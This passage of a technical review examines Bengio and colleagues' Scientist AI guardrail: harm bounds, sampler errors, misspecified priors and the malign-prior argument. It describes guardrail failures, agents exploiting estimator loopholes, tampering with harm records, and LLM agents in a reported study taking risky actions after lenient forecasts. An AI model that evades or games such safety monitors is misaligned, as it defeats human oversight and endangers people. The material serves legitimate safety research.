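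A mentor also limits what the agent can do. Cohen and Hutter prove that, under suitable conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. This helps if the action is dangerous, but it means the agent can surpass the mentor only by choosing better among actions the mentor might take. The guarantees about reward and asking for help apply only in the long run. Cohen and Hutter know of no bound on how long the agent would need its mentor, and their exact method requires too much computation except for very simple sets of theories.

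### Later guarantees for the Predictor

In their 2026 design for the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues propose changing the guardrail so that it compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer, and blocks the answer if the difference is too large. For a probability p, the log-odds are log [p/(1 − p)]. If releasing an answer has a harm probability of 0.0117 and withholding it has one of 0.010, the difference is only 0.16. If withholding it has a harm probability of 0.0001, the difference is 4.8. This change could prevent some overcaution, since the guardrail would no longer block an answer merely because the situation was already dangerous.

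But these probabilities are averages over the posterior, not the highest values in a plausible set. Bengio and colleagues state that their safety guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the unknown truth. In the running example, the guardrail would use a probability of 0.0117 for the risky action even if C were true.

The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns a different danger, namely that training might produce a Predictor that systematically hides harm. It groups all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C_bad be the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. Then

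probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R

For example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in each band were dangerous, and training could increase that fraction at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues have not measured R or C_bad. They argue that R is tiny because causing a major disaster would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, which a Predictor is unlikely to make by chance, and that C_bad is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. But the theorem requires C_bad to be limited, and the absence of a direct reward does not prove that it is, because some property that training does favour could happen to be common among dangerous Predictors.

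The theorem also does not cover mistakes caused only by too little data or computing power. Correctly giving C a posterior of 0.01 would not make a Predictor count as dangerous, even if C were true and the action went ahead. The 2024 bound with a plausible set covers this case, but its proof requires exact posteriors.

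## Finding theories that predict harm and the danger of missing one

The bounds in the previous section depend on the most harmful prediction that any plausible theory makes, so a guardrail has to find the theory that makes it. C is easy to find in a table of three theories, but there are 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs on ten variables, so the guardrail has to search, and it has to search again for every action an agent proposes. A learned sampler can make this much faster. But if the sampler has learned to leave out C, the search will probably fail, and a guardrail that treats a failed search as evidence that the action is safe will allow it.

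### Sampling theories that predict harm

In the 2024 post, Bengio suggests imagining that the action has led to harm and drawing theories that could explain it. Bayes' rule gives their probabilities:

P(τ|harm,D) = P(τ|D) h(τ) / Σ P(τ|D) h(τ)

As before, h(τ) is the probability that the action causes harm under theory τ. In the running example, the denominator is the average risk, 0.0117. A's probability becomes 0.0009/0.0117, or 8%, B's becomes 15%, and C's rises from 1% to 77%. Four draws would then have only a 0.3% chance of missing C, whereas it takes 459 draws from the ordinary posterior to reduce that chance to 1%.

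A GFlowNet can learn this distribution if its reward is the product of prior, likelihood and harm probability. The rewards for A, B and C are then 0.000036, 0.000072 and 0.00036. Their sum, 0.000468, is the new normalising constant, and dividing it by the old one (0.040) gives the average risk of 0.0117 again. The network needs the proposed action as an input because the harm probabilities depend on it.

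This sampler most often produces the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, which is the cautious theory in the bound for independent observations. We can make that theory even more frequent by raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them. The probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 1:2:10. Squaring them gives 1:4:100, so C would come up 95% of the time. Bengio and colleagues suggest this kind of sharpening, called sampling at a low temperature, in their 2024 paper on the bounds. A sharper distribution is harder to sample because the regions between its peaks have lower probability, so they also mention annealing, which starts with a flatter distribution and sharpens it gradually. Sharpening the ordinary posterior would be a mistake, since squaring it would cut C's probability from 1% to about 0.01%.

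The bound with a plausible set instead needs the highest harm probability of any theory in the set. A barely plausible theory that predicts near-certain harm could be rare among the draws if likelier theories predicted moderate harm. For instance, if the average risk were 0.3, a theory like C would come up in only 3% of draws. But a guardrail that also checked the average would already have rejected an action with that much average risk.

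### A failed search and a proof

A single theory like C is enough to reject an action, and anyone can check it by computing its score. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose 300 independent draws, conditional on harm, include no theory with a harm probability of 0.5 or more. Then, with 95% confidence, such theories make up less than 1% of that conditional distribution. If the average risk is 0.0117, their combined posterior probability is below about 0.0002. These bounds hold only if the draws come from the correct distribution.

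Bengio would prefer a mathematical proof that no plausible theory predicts serious harm, and credits his collaborator David Dalrymple with a proposal for obtaining one. A neural network would construct a branch-and-bound certificate, which is a proof that the probability of harm is no higher than some limit. Branch and bound divides the theories into groups and calculates a limit for each group that no member can exceed. It discards the groups whose limit is low enough and splits the others further. With causal graphs, one group might contain every graph that has no chain of arrows from the action to the harmful outcome. The action cannot raise the risk in any of these graphs, so one argument applies to the whole group. A simple program could check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the network that found it.

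The proof would also need upper limits on the posteriors, which depend on the unknown normalising constant. The scores of the theories found so far add up to no more than that constant, so dividing a theory's score by their total gives an upper limit on its posterior. With only A and B known, for example, the limit for C would be 0.0004/0.0396, or about 0.0101, compared with its true posterior of 0.01.

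Proof length is a bigger obstacle. In the satisfiability example from the first section, proving that no theory fits the data means proving that the formula has no solution, and complexity theorists do not expect every such formula to have a short proof. Branch and bound could work well for theories with a convenient structure and run out of time on others. A guardrail that rejected every action without a finished proof would be safe in those cases but not very useful.

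### Three kinds of error

Bengio sorts the errors of a learned sampler into three kinds: slightly wrong probabilities, spurious theories and missed theories.

Small errors in the probabilities matter mostly when the risk is near the guardrail's threshold. If the sampler gave C a probability of 0.008 instead of 0.01, the estimated risk would be 0.0099, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would allow the action. Bengio expects further training to reduce these errors. He also suggests estimating their size from the training error and widening the guardrail's margins to match.

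A spurious theory is one that the sampler produces even though its true posterior is negligible. If the sampler gave a probability of 0.01 to a spurious theory with a harm probability of 0.9, the estimated risk would rise to about 0.021, and the guardrail would be too cautious. Training can correct this error quickly, because the sampler keeps producing the theory and its low score is easy to compute.

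Bengio considers spurious theories not too worrying, because the correct theory would still be among those the guardrail considers. This argument works well for a guardrail that uses the highest harm probability, but less well for one that uses the average. If half the sampler's output were a spurious theory that predicted no harm, the estimated risk would fall to 0.0059. If the share were 60%, C's probability would fall to 0.004, and C would drop out of the plausible set for α = 0.0049 as well.

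Missing a theory is the most dangerous kind of sampler error. If the sampler gives C a probability of 0.0001, the estimated risk falls from 0.0117 to about 0.003, and the guardrail allows the action. Training on the sampler's own output exposes spurious theories because the sampler draws them. It would also correct the error on C if it used C, but C appears only once in 10,000 draws, so the average loss hardly shows the problem.

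Drawing theories conditional on harm helps find C if C isn't completely missing from the sampler's output. C would make up 3% of the conditional distribution computed from this faulty sampler, so 100 draws would include it about 96% of the time. But if the sampler produced C only once in 11 million draws, as in an earlier example, C would make up 0.003% of the conditional draws. Bengio notes that when the same network supplies theories for both the posterior and the search for harm, a theory missing from the posterior is also missing from the search.

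Training a separate sampler on the harm-weighted reward would give some protection against missing C. C has the largest harm-weighted reward, so leaving it out would cause a larger error in that sampler than in the ordinary one. If the separate sampler found C, its normalising constant would imply an average risk of 0.0117, while the ordinary sampler would give 0.003. The disagreement would reveal the problem, unless both samplers had missed C.

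### How theories go missing in practice

*Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes a feedback loop in training. Once a sampler finds the theories that are easy to reach, it mostly generates training paths that lead to them. The loss falls on those paths, and the sampler visits the same theories even more. Training on paths from other sources weakens this loop, but often gives too little signal about rarely visited regions.

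Language models trained as GFlowNets have the same problem. According to *Rooted Absorbed Prefix Trajectory Balance with Submodular Replay for GFlowNet Training* (2026), training on stored texts can make it worse, because they come from a tiny part of the space of possible texts and repeated training on them makes the model favor that part more. The paper's remedy includes choosing stored texts for variety and range of lengths as well as reward.

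*Mixture of GFlowNets* (Younis, Viviano and colleagues, 2026) explains why more of the same training is a poor way to find a theory the sampler has missed. If the sampler reaches a theory with probability ε, finding it takes about 1/ε attempts. A path with three moves that the sampler makes only 1% of the time has an ε of at most one in a million, and each further such move multiplies the number of attempts needed by 100. Larger batches hardly help, because they speed up the attempts without reducing how many are needed.

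### Exploratory sampling

The simplest remedy, used in the earlier training examples, is to make some construction moves at random. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, point out that random moves guarantee every theory some chance of appearing, but that this chance can be negligible. Suppose 10% of moves are random and each random move has 90 options. A path that needs three particular moves the network would never make itself then comes up, on average, at most once in about 700 million attempts. In one of their experiments, with two rings of high reward, a sampler trained this way put most of its probability on one ring and too little on the more distant one.

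They propose training a second sampler to look for theories that the main sampler neglects. It compares the probability that the main sampler implies for each theory with the theory's score. The second sampler's target is zero for theories to which the main sampler gives enough probability. For the others, the target is the score, usually flattened to make the search easier. If the main sampler gave C a probability of 0.0001, C would be the only neglected theory in the running example, and a perfect second sampler would produce nothing else. The main sampler trains on paths from both samplers, weighted by their normalising constants. Without flattening, C would get about 1% of the weight in training, compared with 0.01% when the main sampler trains on its own output.

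Dall'Antonia and colleagues report finding varied, high-scoring objects much faster in tasks that include designing peptides. The second sampler still has to find C before it can learn to produce it, but training pushes it away from A and B, so it wastes fewer attempts on them.

Younis and colleagues instead train up to 64 samplers at once. A classifier divides the objects among the samplers, and each sampler's reward is the original score times the share of the object that the classifier assigns to it. If one sampler covered A and B and another covered C, their normalising constants would be 0.0396 and 0.0004, so using the second sampler 1% of the time would reproduce the posterior exactly. Training several samplers independently would work less well, because they can all settle on the same easy theories.

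In a plant-breeding problem with 1,024 target genotypes, samplers that also exchanged training paths found 39% of the targets. Independent samplers found 31%, and 64 copies of one sampler that pooled their updates found 20%. All three had the same budget of 262 million attempts. Not every missing target is an error, because even a perfect sampler would produce targets with larger penalties less often. But the problem has only 2²⁰ possible genotypes, about a million, so checking every one would have found all the targets with 0.4% of that budget.

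Another of their tests is closer to the problem of finding C. On a grid with a few tiny, isolated peaks, adding samplers did not help any of the methods. Splitting the peaks among samplers helps once they have found some, but here the difficulty was reaching any peak.

### Human theories and more computation

Bengio's second remedy is to include theories that people have already proposed in the sampler's training. If the AI can translate the scientific literature into its own format, training can use every theory in it, and the data would rule out the bad ones. A sampler trained this way should miss only theories that humans have also missed. Bengio describes this as an approximate guarantee.

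The prior over programs would also favour known human theories if the language for describing theories includes the library, because a reference to a paper could then replace a full description. Picking one paper out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, whereas describing a new theory might take thousands.

The main weakness is that most published theories cover only a small part of the world. Predicting an accident at a chemical plant may require combining knowledge of a reaction, the layout of the pipes and the habits of the night shift. Even if the literature describes each of these, it may not describe them together. The sampler would have to assemble the combination itself, and could miss it. Human theories are also least likely to help with new technologies, because people have had little time to think about what could go wrong.

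Bengio's third remedy is to use more computation on difficult decisions. The system could keep sampling and training while it considers an action, much as the Go program AlphaGo improves its network's first guess by searching through possible continuations. The benefit depends on how the system uses the extra computation. For the sampler that gives C a probability of 0.0001, reducing the chance of missing C to 1% would take about 46,000 ordinary draws, but only about 140 draws conditional on harm. The system would also need a reason to regard the decision as difficult, which a confident estimate of 0.003 doesn't provide.

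Bengio says that more computation could, in principle, reduce the training errors to zero. This is much less reassuring for theories that are hard to reach, because the computation required scales as 1/ε.

### Error margins in the 2026 design

In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates the probabilities of statements directly, so a missed theory would appear as a wrong probability. Bengio and colleagues are most concerned about confident errors, and call a Predictor epistemically cautious if these become rare as training continues. For a chosen level ρ, a confident error is an estimate below ρ/2 when the exact posterior probability is above ρ, or the corresponding mistake near 1. If ρ is 0.01 and the exact probability is 0.0117, an estimate of 0.003 is a confident error but an estimate of 0.006 is not, although both would get past a guardrail with a threshold of 0.01.

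The proof that a Predictor trained for long enough is epistemically cautious relies on the strong assumption that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it will receive in use. More precisely, the share of those questions on which its error exceeds some δ must fall to zero while δ shrinks to zero. Every confident error is larger than ρ/2, so once δ is below ρ/2, the share of confident errors must also fall to zero.

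Safety therefore depends almost entirely on this assumption. The training objective has a single optimum, the exact posterior, but training may not reach it. A small average loss also does not guarantee accuracy on the questions that come up in use, which may be rare in training. The design requires training to give a minimum share of its weight to questions about harm. This helps, but the Explainer must still propose the statement that makes a particular action dangerous.

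Even if the assumption holds, it only limits the share of questions with large errors, so large errors on particular questions are still possible. An agent that can try many versions of an action may find one that the guardrail wrongly passes. If the guardrail wrongly passed one dangerous proposal in 10,000, an agent that tried 10,000 unrelated ones would get one through on average. In the 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem that an agent might learn to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

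A safety margin can compensate for errors of a known size. If the estimate is within δ of the exact probability, an estimate below the threshold minus δ means the exact probability is below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 and a δ of 0.004, the guardrail would allow only actions with an estimated risk below 0.006. This would stop the action whose estimate was 0.0099 because one probability was slightly wrong, but not the action whose risk of 0.0117 was estimated as 0.003. Stopping the second action would take a δ of about 0.007 or more, and the guardrail would then allow few ordinary actions. δ is also difficult to estimate, because missing a theory hardly affects the training loss. Bengio and colleagues suggest developing a separate estimator of the Predictor's error for safety-critical decisions, but leave this to future work.

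The system can also abstain, withholding an answer when the predicted harm or the uncertainty is too high. The analysis assumes that abstaining is safe. This is reasonable for a research tool, but perhaps not for a system that controls a power grid or advises an emergency room, and Bengio and colleagues say such cases need separate analysis. Abstention also depends on the Predictor's uncertainty estimate being accurate, and a Predictor that has missed a theory can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

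### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

The 2026 safety theorem from the previous section limits the probability of a dangerous Predictor to at most C_bad × R_shell, where R_shell is the R of that section. In each band of similar training loss, the dangerous share starts at R_shell or less, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The share therefore can't exceed C_bad × R_shell in any band, or on average across the bands. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic if one accepts the limit on C_bad.

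A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it with its guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a chosen amount compared with always abstaining. The calculation uses the exact posterior. It covers the whole period of use because small risks can add up.

To explain why R_shell should be tiny, they imagine a Predictor used as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might take 100 wrongly approved messages per user, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

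Missed theories are a good reason to doubt that the Predictor's errors are independent. Suppose one theory explains how the chatbot's messages harm people, and the Predictor has missed it. The Predictor could then underestimate the harm of all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one in a thousand Predictors in some band missed the theory and this led to enough harm, R_shell would be at least 0.001, however many errors the harm required.

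The gap could make a Predictor dangerous in the running example too. Suppose withholding an answer has a harm probability of 0.0001, and the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by 4 or more. The correct increase for the risky action is 4.8, but a Predictor that gave C a probability of 0.0001 would calculate 3.3, so the guardrail would allow the action. As the second section showed, taking the action ten times has a harm probability of 0.035, which is a log-odds increase of 5.9 over abstaining. If the limit for the whole period were 5, this Predictor would count as dangerous, even though its training never rewarded it for causing harm.

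An appendix to the 2026 paper gives a geometric version of the argument. For example, Predictors with the same loss might differ from the posterior in 1,000 independent directions, and be dangerous only if half of their squared error lies in ten particular directions. If the errors pointed in random directions, at most about 10⁻³⁵⁰ of these Predictors would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this advantage can disappear if the dangerous errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. Errors about a rare theory can lie in such directions.

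They also describe how to test the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers could train many Predictors, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

If the limit on C_bad seems doubtful, the paper offers a simpler result. As the Predictor converges to the posterior, the risk of using it approaches the risk of using the exact posterior. This result does not need C_bad, but it says nothing about a Predictor at any finite stage of training. The main steps of the argument have the following status:

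| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| The Predictor converges to the posterior on questions it receives in use | Assumed |
| Confident errors become rare | Proved, given convergence |
| Margins make threshold decisions reliable | Follows if the size of the error is known |
| A guardrail with the exact posterior keeps the total risk acceptable | Assumed |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued informally |
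| Training does not greatly increase their share | Assumed, with informal support |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given a limit on C_bad |

### Predictive guardrails on language-model agents

Nobody has yet tested this design on a capable agent, but *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler guardrails. In these, a language model forecasts the consequences of an agent's next action, without sampling theories or averaging over a posterior. In the strictest version, the agent could not act until the forecast risk was low enough. The table compares this version with using no forecasts, on digital office work and simulated household tasks.

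| Agent | Office safety score | Office task completion | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guardrail improved safety for all four agents in office tasks, but for only one in household tasks. It also used about six times as many tokens per office task and three times as many per household task.

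Many forecasters had high overall accuracy but missed a large share of the risky actions. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a forecaster that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. Several models also missed more risks when forecasting more than one action ahead.

In a milder version, agents could ask for a forecast and then decide for themselves. Zhao and colleagues describe three cases in which an agent had prepared an action, received a forecast of zero risk and treated it as approval. One agent published something it had already checked, which caused no violation. Another filed a compliance report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of the access rules. The third submitted a dispute unchanged, and the evaluator found a violation in that run too.

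The strict version could also allow an action after identifying its danger. A household agent proposed pouring water into a mug beside a live power strip, and the guardrail blocked it and recommended switching off the strip. The simulator did not allow the strip to be switched off, so the agent proposed pouring again. The new forecast still mentioned the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

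## Errors that a perfect sampler would not remove

A sampler that reproduced the posterior exactly could still make wrong predictions, for reasons that more computation would not fix. The list of theories might not include the true one, the prior might give the true theory too little weight, or the data might not distinguish it from a theory that predicts a different future.

### When the list leaves out the truth

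Posteriors always add up to one, so they don't show whether a theory is missing. In the running example, A would have a posterior of 0.90 even if the true theory were a fourth one that nobody had written down.

Bengio and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that, if the true theory is not among those considered and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The same argument would still bound harm, but the bound would apply to the closest theory instead of the real world, and a theory can predict everyday data best and still be wrong about a rare disaster.

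Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example with two theories equally close to the truth. A coin is fair, but one theory gives heads a probability of 0.2 and the other gives it 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds on the second theory by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails differ by ten or more in about 37% of cases, and the posterior then favours one theory by at least a million to one.

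If heads meant harm, the average of the two theories would equal the true risk of 0.5 before any tosses, but after 100 tosses it would usually be close to 0.2 or 0.8. Taking the highest harm probability in a plausible set would not reliably help. With α = 0.0049, the set would contain only the 0.2 theory in about 38% of cases, and the bound in those cases would be 0.2.

### How an average can do worse than its best theory

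Averaging can also fail when one theory on the list is clearly the best. In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiment, each theory was a linear formula that predicted an outcome from up to 50 inputs and assumed the same amount of random noise for every data point. The real outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. But for about half of the data points, the inputs and the outcome were all zero, with no noise. These points look harmless because they lie exactly on the line the method should learn.

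The list included the correct formula with a substantial prior, but the posterior still moved towards formulas with many more inputs. Until there were about 100 data points, the average had around three times the squared error of the best theory and overstated its own accuracy. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data to do so when the list allowed 100 inputs instead of 50. When the researchers generated data without the zero points, ordinary Bayesian averaging worked very well with either list.

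The failure occurs because Bayes' rule gives more weight to theories that assign the data a high probability, which doesn't guarantee the accurate estimates the user wants. In this experiment, a mixture of complicated formulas could predict the zero points with great confidence and be less certain elsewhere, which no single formula on the list could do. The mixture therefore gave the data a higher probability than the best single theory did, but its estimates of the outcome away from zero were poor.

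A 1998 theorem by Andrew Barron guarantees that, under a logarithmic score, the Bayesian average will not do much worse over time than the best theory, even if every theory is wrong. Grünwald and van Ommen showed that this guarantee does not extend to other tasks. A guardrail's task is one of these, because it must estimate the probability of a particular harm, and most of the data that shape the posterior have little to do with that harm.

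It is a warning sign when the average beats every theory by a wide margin, because that would be very unlikely if the data came from one of them. After about 90 data points, the average was so far ahead of the best theory that Grünwald and van Ommen put the probability of such a lead, under that assumption, below e⁻³⁰, or less than one in 10¹³.

Their remedy is to weaken the evidence by raising the likelihood to a power η, which they call the learning rate:

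P(τ|D) ∝ P(τ) P(D|τ)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the data have no effect. In the running example, η = 0.5 would raise C's posterior from 0.01 to 0.035 and the average risk from 0.0117 to 0.037. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses η by testing how well single theories drawn from the posterior predict each new observation. It tests single theories because a mixture can predict well even when each theory in it predicts badly. In a version of the experiment with polynomials, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4. It did far better than ordinary averaging whenever the theories were wrong in this way, while the usual Bayesian methods of choosing η failed.

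Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and say that further study is needed to learn whether real data cause similar failures. But the experiment shows that even a perfect sampler can give bad predictions for a long time.

### Theories written as programs

One reply is to make the list of theories so broad that the truth is almost certainly on it. The 2026 Scientist AI design requires at least one correct causal model among its theories. Bengio and colleagues defend this requirement by noting that the theories can use natural language, mathematics and code of any length. If the Church–Turing thesis is right, a program can carry out any calculation that follows definite rules, so theories written this way can express every known scientific model.

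The theory of Solomonoff's prior supports this reply. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the observations come from a distribution that a program can compute, the average over all programs predicts them accurately after enough data. Some processes outside the list cause little error, such as a coin whose bias no program can compute, because the list includes programs with very similar biases. Using a list of all programs also reduces the problem in Grünwald and van Ommen's experiment, which arises when a mixture of theories is not itself on the list. A program can mix the predictions of two other programs, so the mixture is usually on the list too, with a somewhat longer description.

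A real system has to limit the length and running time of its programs, and the world it models includes the system itself. If every program may run for at most a day, none of them can fully simulate a world with a computer that runs all of them for a day each. The 2026 design handles part of this difficulty by treating the Predictor's released answers as outside interventions, so that a theory can describe the effects of the answers without predicting the answers. The limits on length and time remain, so every theory in a practical system is probably only an approximation.

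Bengio and colleagues (2024) list partial theories as an open problem. They would like a bound that doesn't require the prior to give weight to a single correct theory of everything. They compare using partial theories to the way people imagine short stories about what could go wrong.

### How much depends on the prior

Even if the truth is on the list, its prior affects both the average and the bounds. A prior that favours short descriptions depends on the language they are written in. Suppose a different programming language made C's description ten bits shorter and left A and B unchanged. That is a little more than one character of plain text, but it would raise C's prior about a thousandfold relative to the others, and the estimated risk from 0.0117 to about 0.82. If the new language made C's description ten bits longer instead, the estimated risk would fall to about 0.0027.

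Data can correct this if they help distinguish between the theories. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that Solomonoff's method eventually succeeds even with a terrible choice of language. But a guardrail has to act before then, and many of the differences relevant to its decisions concern actions that nobody has tried yet.

Philosophers have also questioned whether these priors converge in practice. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) considers two standard objections to Solomonoff's prior, that it depends on the choice of language and that no program can compute it. The usual answers are that different versions of the prior converge with more data, and that computable approximations exist. The paper argues that these answers conflict, because the approximations need not converge in the same way. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a common view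 among Bayesians that a prediction is justified only relative to a prior, and that no prior is universal.

Bengio and colleagues want the prior in the 2026 design to be broad and neutral, and their guarantee does not cover a prior or data that someone has engineered to steer the system towards harm. Deliberate engineering is probably easier to rule out than an innocent choice of language that happens to make an important theory long. One could compute the risk under several languages and reject an action if the risk is high under any of them, but this would add to the overcaution described earlier.

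### Harm that occurs and harm on the record

A theory's prior matters most when no data can change how probable the theory is relative to a rival. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues gives an example of two such theories. Theory τ* uses the harm variable to mean that harm has occurred, while τ† uses it to mean that someone or something has recorded harm. The theories otherwise make the same predictions.

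While the recording process works, harm occurs exactly when the record shows it, so both theories assign the same probability to every observation. The ratio of their posteriors therefore stays equal to the ratio of their priors, no matter how much accurately labeled data arrives.

Suppose an agent proposes switching off a gas detector and then venting a toxic gas. The probability of harm is 0.9 under τ* but 0.001 under τ†, because a detector that is off records nothing. If τ† started out 999 times as probable as τ*, perhaps because a sensor reading is much easier to describe than harm, the average probability of harm would be about 0.002. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would allow the action. The missing record would then make the error worse. It would have a probability of 0.1 under τ* and 0.999 under τ†, so it would make τ† about ten times more probable relative to τ*.

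Bengio and colleagues propose using the plausible set from their second bound. If α is small enough, the set very probably contains both theories until the recording process fails. The guardrail uses the highest harm probability in the set, so here it would use 0.9 and reject the action. If tampering with the records is also a harm under τ*, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, before any false record has lowered the posterior probability of τ*.

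This is a good reason to prefer the highest value in a set to an average, but the proposal depends on two demanding conditions. The records must be accurate until the first act of tampering, whereas real accident records already omit unreported incidents. And α must be small enough to keep τ* in the set. If describing real harm takes 50 more bits than describing the record, τ* starts out about 10¹⁵ times less probable than τ†. An α that small would also admit a great many theories that wrongly predict disaster.

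The example is closely related to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it has inferred about the world instead of what a human observer would conclude. In an online discussion of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, a reader asked whether the estimates of harm would require solving this problem. The person who posted the paper answered that the estimates probably would, and expected Bengio to agree.

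### Agents inside short programs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that a simplicity prior over programs may favour theories that contain agents who manipulate the predictions. The argument is about the exact prior, so a perfect sampler would still have this problem.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an online essay that develops the argument, starts from the fact that Solomonoff's prior penalises long programs but not slow ones. A very short program can simulate a whole universe. The essay's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The essay guesses that about 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a way to read out some of the cells. It gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for such universes.

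The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. Intelligent agents evolve in the simulated universe and discover that their physics is simple.
2. They infer that other civilisations may be using a simplicity prior to make decisions, and that their own universe is one of the programs in it.
3. They work out which data those civilisations would be predicting and arrange for the simplest readouts of their universe to match these data.
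4. Their program predicts well and keeps its weight in the posterior. When an important decision depends on the prediction, they change the output to suit their own goals.

A program that honestly describes our world must specify its physics and also which camera or document the data come from. The second part could take many bits. The agents inside a manipulated program can find the right data by reasoning, which takes time in their universe but doesn't lengthen the program. They can also concentrate on decisions that matter to them. The essay guesses, very roughly, that this focus could be worth a factor of a million to a billion, and perhaps another thousand for choosing only important decisions. If the manipulated program were even 20 bits shorter than the honest one, it would have about a million times the weight, and the data so far could not reduce this advantage.

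According to the essay, a program that predicts honestly and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts honestly, because it contains no instruction to cheat. The agents decide to cheat, just as people in our universe make plans that appear nowhere in the laws of physics.

A more serious objection, raised in *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like?*, is that the agents would struggle to control the output because they cannot observe which parts of their universe the program reads out. If the program has 80 output instructions with three options each, there are about 10³⁸ possibilities, and intelligence does not help anyone guess among equally likely ones. Christiano answers that an honest program faces the same difficulty, because most readouts of a universe don't correspond to any particular camera in it. The agents could ignore readouts they cannot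 influence and control many others at once, for example by arranging star-sized clumps of matter or building vast numbers of cameras. They would not have to be certain of success, either. Making the attempt with a probability of only 1% would put them at a disadvantage of about 7 bits.

Neither side can settle this by calculation, because the result depends on differences in program length that nobody can measure. It is also unclear whether the agents would have enough computing power. One contributor to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* argues that they must be able to understand the prior well enough to control it, using much less computing power than it takes to use the prior. Another replies that such gaps are common, since algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. A limit on running time would at least rule out programs that simulate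 billions of years of history, which makes the argument less worrying for a practical system than for Solomonoff's ideal one.

A related problem can arise without the exact prior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers a predictor that comes to believe its training data are from a simulation. It might then predict that whoever runs the simulation will suddenly change the world. Conditioning it on a very unlikely event could make this problem worse, because a simulation might explain the event better than ordinary causes would.

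### The Scientist AI reply

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent, because conditioning on data gives it no goals. They expect that only a small part of the space of theories contains mechanisms that could support a difficult, harmful plan. If a malicious agent did become the leading explanation of the data, they argue, people could discover it by asking the Predictor for its explanations. The posterior would also assign a high probability to the harm such an agent would cause, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

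This reply works well for a malicious agent in the world the system is predicting, such as a criminal who has forged some of the documents. It works less well for Christiano's agents, who live inside the program that makes the predictions. If they want an action to go ahead, their program will give it a low probability of harm. An accurate average would include that low number, making the guardrail less likely to block the action. The agents could also supply innocent explanations, since their program can answer questions about our world just as an honest theory can.

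The claim about the space of theories is also incomplete, because harmful mechanisms could be a tiny fraction of all programs and still have a large share of the prior. One short program can outweigh a huge number of long ones. The theorem about dangerous Predictors doesn't rule this out, because it measures danger relative to the posterior, and a Predictor that matched a manipulated posterior would have a perfect training score.

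The bound with a plausible set protects better against manipulation than the average does. Suppose a manipulated theory joined the running example with a posterior of 0.9 and a harm probability of zero, and the posteriors of A, B and C fell to a tenth of their old values. The average risk would drop from 0.0117 to 0.0012. If the new theory fitted the data as well as the old average did, C's prior would fall from 0.1 to 0.01, and a 95% guarantee would need an α below 0.0005. C's posterior would be 0.001, so C would still be in the set and the bound would still be 0.9. The agents could make the guardrail too cautious by predicting false harms, but they could not hide a harm that the true theory predicts. The 2026 guardrail uses the average, so it lacks this protection.

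### Is a posterior better than an ensemble?

If the exact posterior has all these weaknesses, a method that needs less compute might do as well. The usual candidate is an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random settings and train separately on the same data. Each network is a rough theory, and a user can average their predictions or take the most cautious one. However, how often a theory appears in an ensemble depends on how easily training finds it, not directly on its posterior probability.

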